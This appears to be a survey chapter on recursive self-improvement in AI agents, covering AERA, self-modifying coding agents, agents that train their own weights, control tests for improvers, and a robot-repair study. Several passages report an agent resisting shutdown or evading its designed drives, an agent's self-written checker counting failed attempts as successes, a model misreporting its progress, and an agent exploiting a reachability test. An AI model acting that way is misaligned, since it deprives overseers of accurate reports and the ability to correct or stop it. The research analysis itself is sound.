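Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, turned AERA's approach into a general proposal called experience-based AI, and cited AERA as its proof of concept. They complained that researchers studying self-improvement usually start with an agent and a proposed change, and ask whether the agent can prove the change beneficial and safe. They thought it much more important to ask where good proposals come from, which this approach ignores. They also doubted that proofs would make an agent safe, because it could prove that every change serves the goal its designers gave it even if they had chosen the wrong goal.

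Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the AERA report, said that the changes an agent makes to itself should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. AERA's models meet all five conditions, since AERA adds them in small pieces alongside existing ones, gives them little influence at first, scores them and can delete them. The agent then doesn't need to prove in advance that a change is an improvement, because it can judge that from the record afterwards.

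Such a record is convincing for learning to order words, but less so for changes that could do serious harm. Deleting a bad model restores the program but doesn't undo what the agent did while using it. Steunebrink gives much of the responsibility for safety to teachers, who must get the agent to understand and follow ethical constraints before it becomes powerful enough to stop people from switching it off. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* proposes a theory of tests to measure that understanding. An agent's designers can prevent it from deleting a drive, but the paper concedes that careful programming cannot rule out subtler ways around one, such as the agent altering its own hardware.

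Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, sets out two conditions for an agent grown from a seed to learn about any subject. The seed must refer to things the agent can observe from the start, and each new phenomenon must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the agent already knows. The agent therefore extends its knowledge outwards from the seed, and it cannot fill a gap unconnected to anything it knows until it learns something that links the two.

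Later versions of AERA have overcome some of the limits of the 2013 version. According to the project's website, OpenAERA, the system now learns causal models by performing experiments. *Autonomous causal generalization*, a doctoral thesis from 2024, adds a method that lets an agent use its familiarity with past situations to decide which causes to consider and what to explore. The method can draw on bad analogies as well as good ones to find new approaches to a task. The thesis reports tests on several robot tasks as a proof of concept.

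### Whether the improvement is recursive

Researchers, not AERA, made those improvements to how AERA learns. The algorithm that builds models from surprises is part of the executive, which AERA cannot change. If only that algorithm counts as the improver, AERA accumulates knowledge but does not improve itself recursively, however many models it writes.

But AERA's models also affect what it learns next. They determine which predictions it makes, and so which surprises it can have, and they influence which observations it keeps when it looks for a cause. A better model can therefore make later learning more productive, as Soar's rules do when they guide its search through later impasses.

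The effect could be large because AERA chains models. It multiplies the reliabilities of the models in a chain to estimate how likely the final prediction is, and it ignores predictions below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. With models of reliability 0.9, AERA can predict at most six steps ahead, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. With models of reliability 0.99, it can predict 68 steps ahead. More reliable models let the agent use plans and predictions that it previously had to ignore.

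Longer chains also produce more predictions that can fail. An AERA model closes one gap, as a Soar rule does, but it then makes predictions of its own, and each failure can reveal another gap. AERA can therefore find more gaps as it learns more, as long as its surroundings contain regularities that its models can express.

This makes a reasonable case for level L2 under Han and colleagues' test, but the recursion is modest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that changing one component does not necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research. A more accurate model of buses, for example, may help only with buses.

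AERA's design also includes a more direct route, in which the agent receives records of its own operation as observations. It can then build models of how it works and use them to adjust its thresholds. It could also learn which sequences of models it runs most often and compile them into faster code, or a second AERA could manage the first. Nivel and colleagues had implemented the self-modelling, but S1 did not use it to control itself, so the interview results don't show that this part of the design works.

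S1's results support level L1, because it kept what it had learned and used it in new conversations. Researchers could test whether this knowledge also sped up its learning by comparing two copies on the recycling interview, one starting with only the seed and one that also had the models from the block-moving task. Nivel and colleagues did not report such a comparison. Even if the second copy learned much faster, both would still build models by the same fixed method, which neither could rewrite to look for causes it cannot observe.

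## Language-model agents that learn from failed tasks

An agent built on a language model is less restricted than AERA in how it learns from a failure. The model that attempts a task can also read the record of the attempt, describe what went wrong and write code to fix it. The agent can store the lesson in the model's weights, in its own program, or in notes or skills that it consults later. Where it stores the lesson affects how much damage a bad one can do. A note affects a task only when the agent consults it, and the agent can delete it, whereas training the weights can alter behaviour on every later task.

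### Lessons stored in notes and skills

Many current agents that store lessons outside the model derive from Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager gets tasks from an automatic curriculum and saves the skills it learns for later use. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), agents like Voyager do not rewrite the mechanisms they use to improve.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to office, media and engineering software. A curriculum agent chooses practice tasks, and an actor agent attempts them by writing and running programs. A verifier agent inspects the result and passes or fails it. The verifier cannot see the actor's reasoning or notes, which makes it less likely to repeat the actor's mistakes. After the verdict, the actor records what it learned and corrects older notes that the new evidence contradicts.

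Practice has a broad stage followed by a deep one. In the broad stage, the curriculum agent assigns roughly eight projects related to the target task, up to four at a time. Actors working in parallel start with the same notes and can't see one another's work. They then update the shared notes in turn, so each can take account of what the previous one wrote. In the deep stage, the actor attempts the target task itself. If it fails, the curriculum agent sets practice that might reveal why, and the actor tries the target again. Only the practice in this second stage is a response to a gap the actor has already met. The broad stage is a search for gaps in advance, as in PowerPlay, but it is limited to projects related to a task that people have chosen.

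One practice project prepared the agent for booking railway seats. The actor had to watch a changing seat map and find the earliest moment when seats D and F were free in the same row. It first read the map at fixed positions on the screen, but a column was about 72 pixels wide if it contained the word "FREE" and about 36 if it did not, so the seats moved whenever availability changed. The actor misread two of the five releases of seats before it discovered the reason. Its monitoring program also failed to compile twice while the actor assumed it was recording. The project's notes for later actors include instructions to locate the columns again after every change and to check that a monitor is producing data.

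Zhu and colleagues used two openly available models, GLM-5.3 as the actor and Kimi-K3 as the verifier and curriculum agent. They tested the system on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long tasks in desktop software, and on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work such as engineering and finance. Both tests give partial credit.

| | OSWorld 2.0, average score | Tasks fully solved | Agents' Last Exam, average score | Tasks fully solved |
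|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIAgent without practice | 71.97 | 31 of 82 | 83.75 | 33 of 67 |
| RSIAgent with practice | 78.98 | 35 of 82 | 84.82 | 34 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.60 | not reported | 82.26 | 35 of 67 |

With practice, the two open models had higher average scores than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both tests. But they already matched it on OSWorld and beat it on the exam without practice, so most of their performance relative to Astra came from how the actor and verifier work together. The comparison is also imprecise because the systems had different harnesses and computing budgets.

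Only half of the OSWorld scores (41) and a minority of the exam scores (19) come from runs with practice. The other tasks keep their original scores. On the practised tasks alone, the average gain is 14 points on OSWorld and almost four on the exam. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers chose at least one large batch of tasks for having fallen short of full marks, and scores on such tasks would tend to rise on a second attempt even without practice.

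A more important limitation is that the agent was tested on the same tasks it had rehearsed, although it never saw the official scores. The result shows that rehearsal works, but not how well the notes would work for a different task in the same software. Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing that when they had RSIAgent improve 40 computer games, with and without its accumulated experience. The experience raised the overall quality score by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100 for games written by each of four models.

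A growing store of lessons can also do more harm than good, like Soar's expensive chunks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a Minecraft benchmark, MC-EvoBench, that resets the world and lets the agent carry over only its memory. Over five runs of one memory-based agent, experience from related tasks lowered its success at the stone-tool stage from 15% to 5%.

### Lessons written into the agent's own code

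*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs software, including its own program. The agent makes a change to itself and then tests it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof first.

It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats this cycle 80 times:

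1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature that it lacks.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
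4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The second step turns a failure on one task into a change that can help with others. For example, if the logs show repairs failing because the agent replaces whole files, it might propose a tool that edits single lines. The actual runs produced better editing tools, better handling of long records and a step in which the agent reviews its own candidate solutions. Keeping weaker agents in the archive matters because a feature may be useless until a later agent adds something that works with it.

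Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems in Python. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For Polyglot, the agents used o3-mini to solve the tasks but still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change their code.

The language model's weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from using the same model better. The benchmarks, the archive's rules and the method of choosing parents were also fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent that can edit programs could in principle rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model, but they did not try this because of the computation involved.

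Later systems change what the agent learns from. A failed attempt may have many explanations, and a parent agent that reads only one log can easily settle on the wrong one. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets an agent examine its attempts at several tasks together, which can help it distinguish a general weakness from a problem specific to one task. The agent can also compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. If the other agent succeeded, the comparison can help the first identify what it lacked. Liu and colleagues report better performance and efficiency on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

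Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. Results from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, cast doubt on this. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, its designers found that an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be (correlations of 0.27 to 0.44), while a score pooled over its descendants predicted this better (0.63 to 0.78). When the designers chose parents by the pooled score, their best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks. With the same budget, the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), in which the best agent so far makes every edit, solved 30. These are single runs, so the differences could be chance.

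The headline scores of these systems are not comparable, because each system was tested on a different selection of tasks and the 2026 system by Liu and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 53% for SICA and 78.3% for the system by Liu and colleagues.

Two other systems differ in when the agent can make changes and what it can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which creates and revises tools in the middle of a task, so it can respond to a gap when it meets one without waiting for a round of evaluation to end. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent can also edit the part of the system that designs modifications.

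### Lessons trained into the weights

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change both its harness and its model. The agent starts as Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in a harness that can do little more than run commands and summarize a long history. In each of ten rounds of up to three hours, it can read its earlier records, invent tests, edit the harness, write training examples and start a training run.

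When the agent submits a new version of itself, a separate program called the Host Controller checks that the new version runs before it takes over the next round. The agent cannot edit the Host Controller, which also keeps the official tests. But the controller does not require a new version to be better than the old one, and in most of the experiments it never reports the agent's scores to it, so the agent has to find its own gaps.

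In one run, Qu and colleagues asked the agent to improve its use of knowledge on unfamiliar questions. They tested it on 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The original system answered 82.0% correctly. A change to the harness raised this to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%.

Each step corresponds to about 15 more correct answers. Forty-eight examples are unlikely to have supplied many of the missing facts, so the training probably changed how the model looked for information or used what it already had. If so, this is closer to what Dietterich called symbol-level learning than to acquiring new knowledge.

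The same run made the agent worse at other things. Here are the final scores of the four runs in which the agent improved itself without seeing benchmark results:

| Goal given to the agent | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Any improvement | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
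| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Of the 16 final scores, eight are higher than at the start, seven are lower and one is unchanged. The agent that gained six points on factual questions lost 12 on science questions, despite instructions to preserve its other abilities. Changes to the harness may also cause losses, as well as training. The agent that was free to choose its own goal changed only its harness and lost nearly five points on SimpleQA. Training and harness changes both apply to every task, including those the agent was already doing well.

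Access to the target test did not reliably help. In another run, the agent's named target was SimpleQA and it could request its score, yet it finished at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it began. Qu and colleagues report one run per condition, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

AdaRSI, a system for simulated robots, retries each part of a task from a saved state and trains the robot's controller only on the parts that remain unreliable. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that this raised success on unfamiliar combined tasks from 4.6% to 13.8%. Training on every part raised it to 12.6%, so training only at the gaps did slightly better and used 28% as much GPU time.

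### Failures that the agent does not notice

An agent can learn from a failed task only if something identifies the failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests that people wrote for each coding task. RSIAgent relies on a language model's judgment, and the agents in RSI-Env mostly have to write their own tests.

Zhu and colleagues inspected failed runs of RSIAgent and found that the agent sometimes turned an unnoticed gap in its knowledge into a permanent rule. In some form-filling tasks, the actor lacked a fact about the user, so it entered a marker for missing data or treated the lack of information as a "no". The verifier passed the form, and the actor saved a rule that such entries were acceptable. Later attempts followed this rule without trying to obtain the fact. Further practice did not expose the mistake, because the curriculum agent set exercises on other aspects of the task. A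 stored lesson can also keep CogRec from asking for information it lacks.

The agent's instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring the actor to track uncertainty and narrow any claim that goes beyond its evidence. On the target task, the verifier can also return "unverified", much like a KWIK learner's "I don't know". The system does not learn from that verdict as a success or a failure. But during practice, the verifier has to choose between pass and fail.

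The failures a verifier misses make an agent's record of what works less reliable when the agent practices on harder tasks. Suppose a verifier catches three out of four failures and never rejects correct work. If the agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, the verifier passes 70, including 10 failures. If the agent moves on to harder tasks and fails 80 of 100, the same verifier passes 40, including 20 failures. An agent that deliberately seeks out difficult cases is therefore especially dependent on its verifier.

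In one run of SEAR, a simulated robot system, the agent wrote and saved its own program for recognizing success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that this program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without such a program.

Stronger models still have this problem. In a 2026 evaluation on simulated physical tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reports of its progress differed from what it had completed. On RLE-Bench, a set of simulated robot tasks, coding agents improved their scores on tests they could consult but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden tests that introduced disturbances. An agent can therefore still have gaps after closing all those that its own tests reveal.

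These results concern errors that an agent has already made. Recognizing beforehand that it doesn't know something is a different ability, which accuracy scores do not measure. An agent that answers 88% of SimpleQA correctly might express doubt about the other 12% or be equally confident in all its answers. Qu and colleagues told the agent to calibrate its confidence, but their tests counted only correct answers.

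Whether an agent learns at all can depend on having tests that run its work. VERSE revises both an agent's harness and the instructions and tools of the program that does the revising. It produced a harness better than the original only when it had such tests.

### Testing whether the improver has improved

Even without a better improver, an agent can get better round after round because it has had more attempts, more computing time or more help from people. The frozen-knowledge control described in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* can distinguish these causes from a better improver. It compares the same improver with and without its acquired knowledge, giving both versions the same new failures, model, tools and budget.

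Suppose an improver for coding agents has kept notes on 50 earlier repairs. Researchers give it records of failures unlike any it has seen, and it designs a way of training agents to avoid them. They then do the same with the notes removed. Each version's training method goes to a fresh copy of the same agent, and an independent test scores the result. If the agent scores 46% with the method designed using the notes and 40% with the other, the notes have made the improver better. In symbols, this first condition is

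$$J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big) > J\big(I^{K_0}(F)\big),$$

where *F* is the set of new failures, *I* is the improver, *K₀* and *K₁* are its knowledge before and after the earlier repairs, and *J* is the score of an agent that learns by the method the improver designs.

The second condition is that the improved improver can use its knowledge to improve itself. Researchers give it further repair records, *H*, and have it propose a revision of itself, once with the notes and once without. Writing ρ for the revised improver, the condition is

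$$J\big(\rho_{K_1}(I^{K_1},H)(F)\big) > \max\Big\{J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big),\; J\big(\rho_{K_0}(I^{K_1},H)(F)\big)\Big\}.$$

In the example, the existing improver produces agents that score 46%. If the improver revised without the notes produces agents that score 48%, the one revised with the notes has to produce agents that score more than 48% to show that the notes helped. A score of 47% would be better than the existing improver's, but the notes would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

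The new failures must differ from those in the notes, or the test measures memory. The test is easier to run on notes or code than on trained weights. Removing the knowledge from weights means going back to an earlier model, which also changes the starting point of the revision.

A related test is the fixed-improver control, in which the original improver makes every change while the rest of the system develops. This shows whether it helps to let the improver change, but not which knowledge was responsible. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* collects results from several software systems that have run one of these controls or something close to it:

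| System | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Improved agents modifying themselves, against the original agent making every change | Gains continued with the first and soon tapered off with the second |
| Hyperagents | An improver that edits itself, against a fixed one, on designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot | Median score of 0.372 against 0.213, with five runs each |
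| SpecRSI | An improver after training on its earlier searches, against the original, on the same program | Gain of 6.9 points against 5.7 |
| VERSE | An improver that revises itself using tests, against a fixed one | 41.05% against 39.20%, with one run each |
| AIDE² | An evolved agent in charge of further improvement, against a human-designed one | 0.780 against 0.782 |
| Predict Before You Modify | A model that learns to predict the effect of each change, against a frozen one | No clear difference |

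SpecRSI comes closest to meeting the first condition, because it gives the old and new improvers the same problem, though some of its other comparisons involved unequal training costs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and VERSE provide less direct evidence for the second condition, from controls that kept the improver fixed. VERSE's advantage is small, and part of it came from the tests, since adding tests to an improver that did not revise itself already gave 39.81%. The last two rows are useful negative evidence, because both systems had a mechanism for becoming better improvers but neither showed that it had become one.

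The Darwin Gödel Machine made real improvements in coding, since its best features also helped other models and worked on a benchmark that had not been used to select them. *Hyperagents* tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agents had also become better at improving agents in general. It gave them a new subject, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and kept the improver fixed. They did no better than the original agent, which made almost no progress. Hyperagents that had practised in other subjects produced an improvement of 0.630 under the same restriction. This comes close to meeting the first condition, because the experienced improver outperformed the inexperienced one on a new problem, but the test compared whole evolved systems and so does not identify the knowledge that helped.

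RSIAgent and RSI-Env lack the control. RSIAgent's comparison with and without notes shows that the notes help the actor do tasks, but not whether they help the curriculum agent choose better practice. Researchers could test the latter by moving the system to unfamiliar software and giving the curriculum agent either its old notes or none. The actor would start without notes in both cases, and researchers would compare how much it learned from each curriculum.

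The second gain in RSI-Env may not be evidence of recursion. The updated agent wrote the 48 examples that produced it, but the original agent might have written equally good ones. Giving the original agent the same records and training service would settle this. Qu and colleagues did not run that control, but they did compare the agent with outside improvers that stayed fixed. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 86.6% in little more than an hour by changing only the harness. Most of the gain was therefore possible without the improver itself improving. But Sol and the self-improving agent are different models, so Sol's result cannot show what the original agent would have achieved.

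SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine also lack a comparison with a fixed improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* finds no robotic system that has met either condition. Testing is easier in software because coding tests are quick and do no damage. On hardware, each repetition of the proposed experiment would require training four robot controllers separately, which would take about 1,200 practice attempts in total at the rate used in one existing study.

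Passing the test would show that knowledge from earlier repairs made later repairs better with the same resources, but not that the advantage keeps growing. SpecRSI's updated improver produced gains about 1.2 times as large as the original's. If every update had that effect, the gains per search would roughly double after four updates. If the first update had already captured most of what there was to learn, they would stay near 1.2 times the original. A single comparison can't distinguish these two cases. It also leaves out the resources used to acquire the knowledge, which could exceed those it saves.

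The underlying language model may also limit improvement. STOP, an earlier system in which a code-improving program revises its own source code, got better over a few rounds with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. Its designers did not consider it full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

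## A robot-software agent that ran for 123 rounds of repair

Agents that repair software can check each change against quick, exact tests that people have already written, but a household robot comes with no such tests. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang Jiaming, 2026) describes an attempt to build them and use coding agents to improve the robot. The agents watched a simulated robot fail at kitchen tasks, worked out which capability it lacked, and wrote a skill or installed a model to supply it. Wang, at the National University of Singapore, ran the system for 123 rounds over several weeks. The agents found and filled a real gap, but the robot never completed its main task.

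### How a round worked

The main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, after moving anything already on that shelf to other shelves. This takes about 15 steps, and the robot cannot see the condiments at the start. Wang later added two easier tasks, putting an item in a cabinet and putting an item in the sink.

A task program lists the steps and what each should achieve. Each step calls a skill, such as grasping, and skills can call ready-made models that find objects in images or plan movements. One round went as follows:

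1. The robot attempted each task in four fixed scenes.
2. An evaluator program, which could read the true positions of objects from the simulator, judged each step and gave a short diagnosis such as "no grasp contact".
3. For each gap selected, a proposer agent received the diagnosis, records of earlier attempts, and camera images from the start and end of the failed step. It had up to three attempts at changing the code.
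4. If the proposer decided that no code would help because a model was missing, it filed a request. A research agent then looked for a suitable model, installed it and tried it on the recorded failures.
5. Changes that passed the tests went into use in the next round.

A third agent wrote the task programs. All three agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort for the first 75 rounds, then on GPT-6 Astra, at low effort for nine rounds and medium effort for the rest. The robot never called these models while it was working.

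To test a code change, the system first replayed the exact failure with the new code. It then compared the old and new versions on fresh scenes and on a fourth task that the proposer never saw. Wang later added tests on hidden recordings of failures and on other skills that a change might affect.

The agents could change the task programs, the skills and the set of installed models. Only people could change the harness, which included the evaluator, the tests, the memory of earlier attempts and the description of the robot's motors. People were not allowed to write skills, task programs or code for connecting models.

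### Searching for objects out of view

The agents' instructions did not include the fact that the condiments started out of view. The robot's object finder returned positions with high confidence for objects that looked similar to the condiments, and the proposer tried to improve the ranking of these guesses. After the second round, Wang corrected the evaluator so that it reported when no camera could see the target.

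The proposer then changed its approach and asked for a model that chooses where to look. It found that the planner it received treated the robot's own starting position as an obstacle, requested a repair, and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot searched whenever it could not see its target. The agents supplied the model, the repair and the skill, but only after a person corrected the description of the failure.

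Wang reports that out-of-view failures then disappeared, but the round-by-round record lists "target not in view" among the problems the proposer worked on in round 17 and many later rounds. One attempt at the sink task failed for that reason in the final round.

The overall results were poor:

| Task | Completed runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 486 | 0 |
| Cabinet | 256 | 0 |
| Sink | 230 | 14 |

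In nine of the 14 successes, an intermediate step had failed. The robot sometimes opened its gripper in the wrong place, and the object happened to fall into the sink. Yet the system had accepted 57 changes to the skill library out of 847 attempts.

### Three conditions for a repair to help

Wang argues that the agents' coding ability was rarely the obstacle. An accepted repair makes the robot more successful only under three conditions, which Wang names: the evidence describes the failure correctly (representability), a fix exists within what the agent may change (expressibility), and the tests can detect the benefit (resolvability). All three held for the search skill once the evaluator reported what the cameras could see.

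The first condition failed when the robot had to reach for objects. The evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The proposer wrote a skill that parked the robot almost exactly at that distance, and Wang found 276 recorded successes within a millimetre of the limit, but the arm could not complete the grasps that followed. A torso lift would have helped the robot reach the top shelf, but the description of the robot's motors omitted it. The proposer reported missing information of this kind 34 times. The description also understated the speed of the wheeled base by a factor of 23.

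The second condition failed on the phrase "the top shelf". The robot had two models for locating things in images. SAM 3 takes a short phrase and outlines everything that fits it, so it can find shelves but cannot identify the top one. Florence-2 accepts a longer description, but for such requests it marked a vague area across several shelves. The proposer could not change how either model processed a phrase, so it wrote geometric rules about edges, recesses and boundaries, until the skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code.

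These rules fitted particular views of the fridge. The system had recorded two scenes in which the step failed, and all 27 of the proposer's attempts fixed the same scene but not the other. A fix in round 36 passed every test, but the problem returned after the task programs and the robot's viewpoints changed. In the last 21 rounds, three of the four fridge scenes failed at this step every time.

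A vision-language model could probably have solved the problem. Wang gave four recorded images to Qwen2.5-VL, which has seven billion parameters, and it correctly located the top two shelves in all four. That is a very small test, but the proposer was itself a larger vision-language model and received images of the failed steps. It could only pass on what it saw by writing code. It kept asking for repairs to Florence-2 until a person suggested vision-language models. The research agent then installed several, but no skill ever called them.

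Another project suggests that letting such a model control the robot directly works better. In *HexaShell*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first had a coding agent write tools for each task in a tabletop set. After 769 rounds of repair, the agent had about 78,000 lines of code, which passed only 36% of the trials used to develop them. In seven tasks, the tools contained object sizes copied from the practice scenes. Gao and colleagues replaced all this with 14 general tools and had GPT-6 Astra choose each movement from camera images. This version succeeded in 59.3% of trials on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and in 85.6% when also given about a page of written guidance per task. The two versions differ in too many ways to show which change mattered most, and neither was tested on Wang's fridge task.

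The third condition failed in two ways. The replay test required a change to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures for a gap. Most gaps had only one or two recorded failures, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected before it reached the tests on fresh scenes. The system also accepted 22 changes between rounds 40 and 65 that had neither won nor lost any fresh comparisons. The results were noisy as well. When the system repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had performed differently, 16 of the differences did not reappear.

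### How much one better step adds

Even a real improvement to one skill may hardly affect a long task. Let *pⱼ* be the chance that step *j* succeeds, given that all the earlier steps did. The chance of completing a task with *m* steps is then

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m .$$

The steps do not have to be independent, because each chance already takes the earlier successes into account. Now suppose a repair raises *pⱼ* by Δ*pⱼ* and leaves the other chances as they were. The old and new products differ only in that factor, so subtracting one from the other gives

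$$\Delta S = \underbrace{(p_1 \cdots p_{j-1})}_{\text{reaching the step}} \times \Delta p_j \times \underbrace{(p_{j+1} \cdots p_m)}_{\text{finishing afterwards}} .$$

Take an invented task with 15 steps. The first succeeds 45% of the time, the next three 70%, the fifth 50% and the last ten 80% each. The chance of reaching step five is 0.45 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.154, which is about three trials in 20. The chance of finishing after it is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. If a repair raises step five from 50% to 80%, then

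$$\Delta S = 0.154 \times 0.3 \times 0.107 \approx 0.005 .$$

The robot's success rate rises by half a percentage point, from 0.8% to 1.3%.

A repair to the first step would add little more. Raising that step from 45% to 75% would add 0.55 points, because the robot would still have to get through everything that follows. The position of a step matters much more for how often the agents see it fail. Here is where 1,000 runs of the invented task would end:

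| Step | Runs that reach it | Runs that fail there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 2 | 450 | 135 |
| 3 | 315 | 95 |
| 4 | 220 | 66 |
| 5 | 154 | 77 |
| 6 to 15 | 77 | 69 |

The first step accounts for more than half of all failures, and the last ten together for 7%. An agent that learns from failures will therefore spend most of its effort on the first step. Later steps are also harder to test. It takes roughly 40 trials of each version to distinguish a 50% success rate from an 80% one. If every trial has to start at step one, each version needs about 260 runs for 40 to reach step five. Detecting the improvement from the success rate of the whole task would take thousands of runs.

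Wang calls this pattern frontier lock, and it was more severe in the real system than in the invented example. From round 66 on, 57% of fridge runs failed at the first step and only 2.7% got past the fourth. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which every task needs first. In round 118, the system accepted a grasping skill that had performed better in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, including one from the hidden task, but none of the next 60 runs completed a task.

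Repairing the first step can expose failures in later ones. In the invented task, if a repair raised the first step's success rate from 45% to 95%, about twice as many runs would reach step five, and the agents would start to see its failures. The fridge task stayed stuck at its first step, finding the top shelf, because the agents had no workable way to fix it.

The step that needs repair may also come before the one that fails. If the robot parks in the wrong place, it may fail two steps later when it moves its arm. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robot programs that do not check their progress, where an error in the middle shows up only at the end. Wang's evaluator checked each step but attributed a failure to the step where it appeared, so the proposer sometimes worked on the wrong skill for many rounds.

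### The repairs that people made

People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about twice the number of library changes the system accepted. Most of the repairs concerned what the agents were told, what they remembered, or what the tests rewarded.

One fault affected requests for new models. The proposer could save a request in either of two places, but the system treated anything in one of them as a code change. It tested the requests saved there, found that they did not move the robot, and recorded 88 failed attempts. The proposer later saw the request in its history and assumed that someone was dealing with it, so it did not work on the top-shelf problem. Wang's remedy was to record whether the system had tested and rejected an idea or had never tried it.

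Changing the wording of the instructions also seemed to matter more than increasing reasoning effort, which made no visible difference. After Wang added a paragraph warning that the tests would reject repairs specific to one scene, the proposer declined nearly every gap in rounds 93 and 94. A new paragraph explained that rejected attempts would help later ones, and in round 96 the proposer tried a repair in 11 of 12 attempts.

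Some repairs may have taken minutes, and another robot could reuse many of them, so their number does not measure labour. But the repairs do affect whether the system counts as recursive. Han and colleagues treat the procedures that accept changes as part of the improver. By that definition, Wang's improver got better over the run, but largely because people improved it. The agents helped by pointing out problems. When the proposer refused to change a skill and gave a reason, it had often found a real fault in the harness, which it had no authority to fix.

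Repairing the harness was also not enough for the fridge task to succeed. The record lists no new harness problems after round 112, yet the task failed in all 11 remaining rounds.

### Why ASPIRE and ENPIRE did better

Wang is the only author and reports a single run in one kitchen layout, with no control group. The first sink successes came in round 78, after a series of harness repairs and soon after the switch to GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Wang recommends starting tests at the step that changed, allowing agents to choose a different kind of model, and letting them improve the harness under separate tests. The run did not test these recommendations, but Wang proposes an experiment for each that could refute it.

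Two other projects report large gains from similar loops. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a detailed record of every call a robot program makes. In one case, the robot could see a radio on a table but could not get close enough to pick it up. The record showed that the program kept choosing positions so close to the table that the planner rejected them. The agent wrote a routine that tried other angles, and the routine became a reusable skill. A separate agent has to reproduce a skill's success before the system adds it to the library.

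Compared with an earlier coding agent, ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 raised success at passing an object between two robot arms from 20% to 92%. It raised success at fetching the radio from 56% to 88%. Lu and colleagues also found that the detailed records and the repair loop built on them together raised average success on a set of short tabletop tasks from 14% to 62%. This supports Wang's view that agents need good descriptions of failures and reliable tests, though it does not separate the effects of the two. ASPIRE also practised on 10 to 25 scenes per task and tested the results on others, whereas Wang's system kept returning to the same four.

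Other ASPIRE results qualify Wang's claim that the agent is rarely the obstacle. With the same harness, the success rate on one group of tasks was 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger model can evidently help a lot when the harness gives it usable evidence and the robot has the tools it needs. ASPIRE's agents cannot add new basic tools for sensing or movement, so a gap like the top shelf could stop them too.

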